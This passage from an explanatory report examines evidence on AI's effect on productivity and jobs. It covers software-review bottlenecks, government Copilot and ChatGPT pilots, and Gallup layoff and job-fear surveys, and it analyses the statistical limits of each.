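They attribute the loss to human bottlenecks: someone still has to decide what to build, check the code and release it. They estimate an "elasticity of substitution" of 0.25 between AI and human effort. The elasticity measures how easily one can replace the other, and a value well below 1 means that they mostly need each other. A standard formula shows what this implies. Let A be the amount of AI-assisted work and H the amount of human work, with both equal to 1 at the start. If the two are equally important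 (an assumption made here for simplicity), output is

output = (½ × A⁻³ + ½ × H⁻³)^(−1/3)

The exponent −3 comes from the elasticity (1 − 1/0.25). If AI-assisted work (A) rises by 180%, to 2.8, and the human part (H) stays at 1, output rises by only 24%. Even unlimited AI-assisted work would raise output by no more than 26%, unless people also sped up the human part or handed some of it to AI. AI that can reliably review and test code would raise this limit, so the estimate applies to the tools and working methods of the study period.

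The two studies are reasonably consistent. He and colleagues measured a middle stage of production, where a large gain is still visible, and found the strain in review that the bottleneck explanation predicts.

### What government pilots found

Government trials of chatbots have mostly relied on participants' own estimates. Pennsylvania's state government gave ChatGPT to 175 employees and reported in 2025 that they saved an average of 95 minutes on days when they used it. We can't infer much about a typical week from that average without knowing how many days they used ChatGPT, and we can't apply it to employees who would rarely open a chatbot.

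In a much larger trial in late 2024, the British government gave Microsoft's Copilot to about 20,000 civil servants, who estimated that it saved them 26 minutes a day. That is 130 minutes over five days, almost exactly what the Real-Time survey implies for an average US user. The match suggests that government users save about as much time as others, though it may be partly luck, since the trial and the survey involved different tools and questions.

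Britain's Department for Business and Trade observed people doing set tasks in its own Copilot trial. Copilot users summarized reports faster and better than colleagues without it. They made slides faster but worse, and analyzed spreadsheet data more slowly and less accurately. The department found no evidence that the time savings had raised its productivity. The trial was small and the software has improved since, but it shows how an average of minutes saved can hide tasks that AI makes slower or worse.

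### Why individual gains can disappear

Even a large gain on one task becomes small when spread over all the work an organization does. Bick and colleagues express the total as a sum over tasks:

total gain = Σ (task's share of all work × share of workers using AI for it × gain when they use it)

Suppose that writing reports takes up 10% of an organization's work, that 61% of the people who write them use AI for it, and that AI makes those people 40% more productive. The organization's overall productivity rises by about 2.4% (0.10 × 0.61 × 0.40). Employees could truthfully describe a big improvement in their report writing even though an executive would see nothing unusual in annual sales.

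The formula also assumes that people turn the time they save into more output. Someone who finishes a report an hour early might start another, check the first one more carefully, catch up on email or go home. All of these have some value, but only the first produces more reports. If a finished report waits two weeks for a manager's approval, saving an hour on it hardly gets it to the customer any sooner. A firm also needs customers for the extra output. If its sales and staff stay the same, so do its sales per employee, however much time employees save.

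Kemp suggests the gap between individual and company gains exists because many organizations haven't redesigned their work around AI. The software studies support part of this, since faster coding moved the delay to review and release. But the lack of redesign can't be the whole explanation, because AI assists only 6.3% of work hours. Saving a third of each of those hours would save about 2% of total work time, even if no other step delayed the work.

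In government, productivity gains from AI might not appear in national statistics, even if an agency used all the time saved to improve its service. Most public services have no market price, so the statistics largely value them at what they cost to provide. If a benefits office decided twice as many claims with the same staff and budget, the statistics would show little or no productivity growth. To measure the improvement, the agency would have to track claims decided per employee, waiting times and errors, and compare offices that use AI with similar offices that don't.

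## Are jobs being lost as AI use rises, and do workers expect it?

Gallup's surveys show little sign that many workers had lost their jobs directly because of AI by early 2026. Other data show weak hiring for office jobs, but researchers disagree about how much of that is due to AI. Even so, workers have grown more worried. In February 2026, 18% of employees thought it likely that AI or automation would eliminate their job within five years.

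### What employees saw at work

In the February survey, Gallup also asked employees whether their organization was hiring and expanding its workforce or letting people go and reducing it. Kemp compares organizations that have adopted AI with those that have not:

| Employer | Expanding | Cutting | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All sizes, adopted AI | 34% | 23% | +11 |
| All sizes, not adopted | 28% | 16% | +12 |
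| 10,000 or more employees, adopted AI | 30% | 33% | −3 |
| 10,000 or more employees, not adopted | 36% | 23% | +13 |

Both expansion and cuts were more common in organizations that had adopted AI, and the balance between them was almost the same as elsewhere. Adopters looked worse only among the largest employers, where 33% of respondents reported cuts and 30% reported expansion. That difference may be due to chance, since its margin of error would be about 4 points if about 3,000 respondents worked for large adopters. But the ten-point gap in cuts between large adopters and other large employers is too big to be chance.

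These percentages measure how many people saw cuts, not how many jobs were lost. If a company with 50,000 employees lets 500 go, nearly all of the remaining 49,500 could truthfully report a reduction, although only 1% of the jobs are gone.

Employees also can't usually tell why their employer is cutting jobs. AI adoption is most common in industries such as technology and finance, which may be shrinking for other reasons, including too much hiring during the pandemic. A company can also cut staff to pay for AI, rather than because AI is doing their work.

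Job cuts and AI use have both risen in the federal government, but the cuts happened mainly because the administration had decided to shrink the federal workforce, which it would have done without AI. In *U.S. Workers Continue to Report Downsizing*, James and Pendell found that nearly 38% of federal employees said their employer was letting people go, compared with 19% in state and local government and 17% in for-profit companies.

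The trend over time is no clearer. The share of all employees reporting cuts nearly tripled between the second quarter of 2022 and the third quarter of 2025, when AI use was also growing fast. It then held steady at about 21% into early 2026, while total use rose another five points. (This 21% is higher than Kemp's figures imply, most likely because James and Pendell left out the roughly one in ten employees who didn't know.)

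### Were non-users more likely to lose their jobs?

James and Pendell also compared employed people with people out of work because of a layoff. Among the laid-off, 62% had been non-users of AI, compared with 50% of the employed. Frequent users made up 22% of the laid-off and 28% of the employed.

One heading refers to workers who "never used AI", but the non-user group is everyone not counted in total AI use, including people who use AI once a year or less.

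An odds ratio expresses the size of the difference. Among the laid-off there were 62 non-users for every 38 users, and among the employed there were 50 for every 50:

odds ratio = (62 / 38) / (50 / 50) = 1.63

Non-users' odds of being in the laid-off group were therefore about 1.6 times those of users. Bloomberg's *Tech Workers Who Rarely Use AI Face Triple the Layoff Risk* (2026) reports that the study had 660 unemployed respondents. If the design effect was typical of Gallup's workforce survey, the 95% range for the odds ratio would be about 1.3 to 2.1, so chance is unlikely to explain the difference.

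Occupation is a better one. James and Pendell controlled for age, education, industry and time since the layoff, but not for occupation. Suppose there were only two kinds of occupation, one in which 80% of people are non-users and one in which 20% are, and that AI use had no effect on who lost their job within either. This invented example shows what a survey would find if layoffs were more common in the low-use occupations:

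| | Per 1,000 employed | Non-users among them | Per 1,000 laid off | Non-users among them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low-use occupations | 500 | 400 | 700 | 560 |
| High-use occupations | 500 | 100 | 300 | 60 |
| Total | 1,000 | 500 (50%) | 1,000 | 620 (62%) |

The totals match Gallup's exactly, even though learning to use AI would not have protected anyone from a layoff. For the totals to match, layoffs would have to be about 2.3 times as common in the low-use occupations as in the others (700/500 divided by 300/500).

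The relevant differences would have to be between occupations narrower than desk work and manual work. Technical and professional employees made up 37% of both the laid-off and the employed, and fully remote workers, who are mostly the kind of people who use AI, were overrepresented among the laid-off. A technology company that lays off recruiters and support staff but keeps its programmers would produce such a pattern, even after controlling for industry.

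Timing could explain more of the gap. BeInCrypto's *AI Holdouts in Tech Face 3 Times Higher Layoff Odds, Gallup Finds* notes that Gallup asked how often people "use/used" AI at work, so laid-off workers were describing a job they had left. Four in five had lost that job within the past year. If the typical laid-off worker had left in August 2025, the fair comparison would be with employees at that time, 55% of whom were non-users. The odds ratio would then fall from 1.63 to 1.33. James and Pendell say the pattern holds after they account for the time since the layoff, but they don't explain how they did this for people who still had a job.

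The study also leaves out people who lost a job and had already found another, because Gallup counts them as employed. The Bureau of Labor Statistics counted 1.9 million layoffs and discharges in March 2026. At that rate, there would be nearly 23 million a year, far more than the number of people out of work at any one time. If employers laid off 10 of every 100 users and 10 of every 100 non-users, and seven of the users but only five of the non-users had since found work, Gallup would count 3% of users and 5% of non-users as laid off, although both groups had faced the same risk of layoff.

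Those are also the figures NDTV gives for workers outside the technology industry, a 3% layoff risk for regular AI users and 5% for others. In technology, the figures were 6% and 18%, which led to headlines that workers who don't use AI regularly face triple the risk. This comparison defines regular use as at least monthly, so someone who used AI a few times a year is counted among the others. It also rests on few people, since only 13% of the 660 laid-off workers, or about 86, had worked in technology. If they were split evenly between the two groups, the true ratio could be from about 1.5 to 6.

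James and Pendell write that people who use AI at least monthly "appear more insulated from layoffs", but they acknowledge that differences in role or skill could explain this. Jones reported that AI users are also more likely to hold good jobs to begin with, which may be safer. James and Pendell's study therefore doesn't show that using AI more would help a worker keep their job.

### Who blames AI for layoffs?

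When Gallup asked laid-off workers to give the main reason for their layoff in their own words, 1% (about seven of 660) named AI or automation. Allowing for sampling error, the true share is probably no more than about 2%.

But workers know only the reason their employer gave for the layoff, or the one they guessed. Many cited restructuring, cost-cutting or the elimination of their role, and James and Pendell point out that AI could have influenced any of these decisions. Companies, by contrast, recently cited AI more than any other reason for job cuts, according to The Spokesman-Review's *Tech workers who don’t embrace AI face triple the layoff risk*. They have an incentive to do so, because becoming more efficient sounds better to investors than having hired too many people or losing sales.

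Another poll found more people who blamed AI for a job loss. Fortune's *ChatGPT said you'd lose your jobs right now* (2026) reports on a survey of 1,250 employed adults, in which about 3% said they had lost a job to AI between 2023 and 2026. In the same survey, 6% said they had moved into a role that AI created, and 9% said they had received a promotion linked to AI.

The gap between the 3% and Gallup's 1% is larger than it looks, because the 3% is a share of workers and the 1% is a share of laid-off people. Three percent of roughly 160 million US workers is about 4.8 million people. At March's rate, employers would have made about 68 million layoffs in three years, and 1% of those is about 0.7 million. Some of the difference probably comes from the questions, since a survey about AI prompts people to think of AI, while Gallup asked for the main reason and let people name anything. The 3%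 also leaves out anyone who lost a job to AI and was still out of work.

### How many workers fear for their jobs?

Gallup measures fear of losing a job to technology in two separate surveys, and news reports easily confuse them.

| | Workforce survey | Work and Education poll |
|---|---|---|
| What it asks | How likely it is that the job will be eliminated | Whether the person worries about the job becoming obsolete |
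| Cause named | AI or automation | Technology |
| Period | Next five years | "In the near future" |
| Method | Web survey of 23,717 employees | Telephone poll with roughly 500 employed people |
| Latest result | 18% (February 2026) | 27% (August 2026) |
| A year or so earlier | 15% | 20% |

The 15% comes from LatestLY, and the 27% comes from *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology* (Saad, 2026). Gallup (2023) gives the wording of the worry question, which 491 employed people answered that year.

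The figures of 18% in February and 27% in August do not show that fear rose, because one question asked about likelihood and the other about worry. Someone who sees a one-in-ten chance of losing their job could reasonably call it unlikely and still worry about it. "Technology" also covers more than AI, and people may answer a telephone interviewer differently from a web form.

The seven-point rise in worry is also less certain than the smaller rise in the workforce survey. Gallup (2026) gives a margin of error of 4 points for the August poll's full sample of about 1,200 adults. That implies about 6 points for 500 employed people and about 7 for the year-to-year change, so the rise is at the edge of what chance could produce. The longer trend is more convincing. Worry stayed between 13% and 17% from 2017 to 2021 and reached 22% in 2023 (Gallup, *More U.S. Workers Fear Technology Making Their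 Jobs Obsolete*), and the latest figure, 27%, is a new high.

In 2023, almost all of the increase in worry about technology came from college-educated workers, who had previously worried less than others. That was the first poll in this series after ChatGPT appeared, and graduates are the people most likely to use AI at work. In the same poll, more workers worried about cuts to their benefits (31%) than about technology, while 24% worried about lower wages and 20% about an ordinary layoff.

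People are more pessimistic about jobs in general than about their own. In Ipsos' *American workers assess AI impact* (2026), two thirds of workers expected AI to make things worse for workers by eliminating jobs. Ipsos ran the poll for the Groundwork Collaborative, an advocacy group.

### Why frequent users fear more

Workers who frequently use AI are more afraid of losing their jobs to it. Makridis reports in *Using AI More Does Not Reassure Workers, Managers Do* that frequent users are more than twice as likely as occasional users to expect their job to disappear within five years.

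Where frequent AI users work partly explains why they are more likely than occasional users to expect to lose their jobs. In organizations that have adopted AI, 23% of employees thought they were likely to lose their job to AI or automation, which implies about 15% among everyone else. Almost nine in ten frequent users work for adopters. If fear depended only on the employer, about 22% of frequent users would expect to lose their job, at most one and a half times the rate among occasional users. The actual difference is larger, so something else must also contribute.

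The most obvious possible explanation is the kind of work people do. A translator who uses AI every day because it can translate has good reason to wonder how long the job will last, while a plumber who asks a chatbot about a part twice a month does not. Frequent users also see how quickly the software improves. Fear could also lead to use, if people who feel threatened by AI decide they had better learn it.

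Makridis writes that AI use "raises anxiety about job displacement", except where employees are exposed to well-structured management practices. Those practices may explain the exception, but well-managed companies may also be the ones that are growing, which would make their employees feel safer however well those companies introduced AI.

Frequent AI users are more likely to fear losing their jobs, yet they make up a smaller share of laid-off workers. These findings are compatible because the layoff study covers a past year or two in which AI mostly assisted people, while the fear question is about the next five years.

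### Jobs that employers never filled

If AI reduces employment mainly by making employers hire fewer people, Gallup's surveys will largely miss it. They track job losses through employees who report cuts and laid-off workers who give a reason, and a graduate who never got a first job is in neither group.

The Burning Glass Institute, which studies the labor market, and RAISE US, a nonprofit that promotes retraining, looked for this effect in national data in a November 2026 report, summarized in *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026). They found 31.9 million white-collar jobs, 1.5 million fewer than the trend from 2005 to 2019 would predict. White-collar employment had fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy added 4.4 million jobs. They attribute the 1.5 million gap to less hiring, not to layoffs.

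The 700,000 is a count of lost jobs, but the 1.5 million gap depends on how employment would otherwise have changed. If the underlying growth rate had slowed by 0.2 percentage points a year after 2019 for reasons unrelated to AI, expected employment would be about 0.5 million lower and the gap would be a third smaller.

The decline also began too early for AI to have started it. The Burning Glass Institute's *Rough time for office workers* (2026) dates the losses in finance, insurance, information and business services to late 2022, around the time ChatGPT came out. Even in May 2023, only 4% of employees used AI daily. The institute lists the correction of pandemic-era overhiring, streamlining and automation among the causes, and the November report adds higher interest rates. AI could still have deepened or prolonged the decline.

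The evidence on entry-level jobs more closely matches what we would expect from AI, since it is good at the routine tasks that employers often give to beginners. In industries with widespread AI use, the entry-level share of job postings in the year to June 2026 was 3% to 8% below its average since 2021, while in the economy as a whole it hardly changed. The drop is modest, since an average share of 20%, for example, would have fallen to between 18.4% and 19.4%.

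RAISE US has an interest in the answer because it exists to help workers displaced by AI. It started with more than $500 million, and its main partners include Amazon, Microsoft, Anthropic and the OpenAI Foundation, according to *AI is plowing through the workplace* (Boak, 2026). The RAISE US report is nonetheless cautious about the cause.

*AI Created Recession-Like Job Market for Some New Grads* (Palmer, 2026) is less cautious. It describes a job market as tough as in a major recession for some recent graduates, especially in computer science. AI use is highest in programming, so an effect on jobs should appear there first, but a slowdown after the pandemic hiring boom would show up there too.

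The University of Warwick's *remote work, not AI, is linked to declining early-career hiring* describes a study that links the fall in junior hiring after the pandemic to working from home. Beginners learn by sitting near experienced colleagues, so a company whose staff are rarely in the office may benefit less from hiring them. Yannick Schindler, a co-author of the study, says that AI may still matter for junior hiring but "wasn't the main culprit" in the slowdown.

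The effects of AI and remote work are hard to separate. People in remote-capable jobs are about twice as likely as others to use AI, so an industry with widespread AI use will usually have a lot of remote work too. If a study compares industries on only one of these factors, its estimate will include some of the other's effect.

Gallup's layoff data lend some support to the idea that remote work matters. Fully remote workers made up 25% of the laid-off but 13% of the employed, an odds ratio of 2.2, compared with 1.6 for non-users of AI. But these data cover layoffs, not hiring, and many remote workers are in the technology industry, where layoffs were common anyway. A better test would compare junior hiring in occupations that are equally easy to do from home but differ in how much of the work AI can do, such as programming and in-house legal work.
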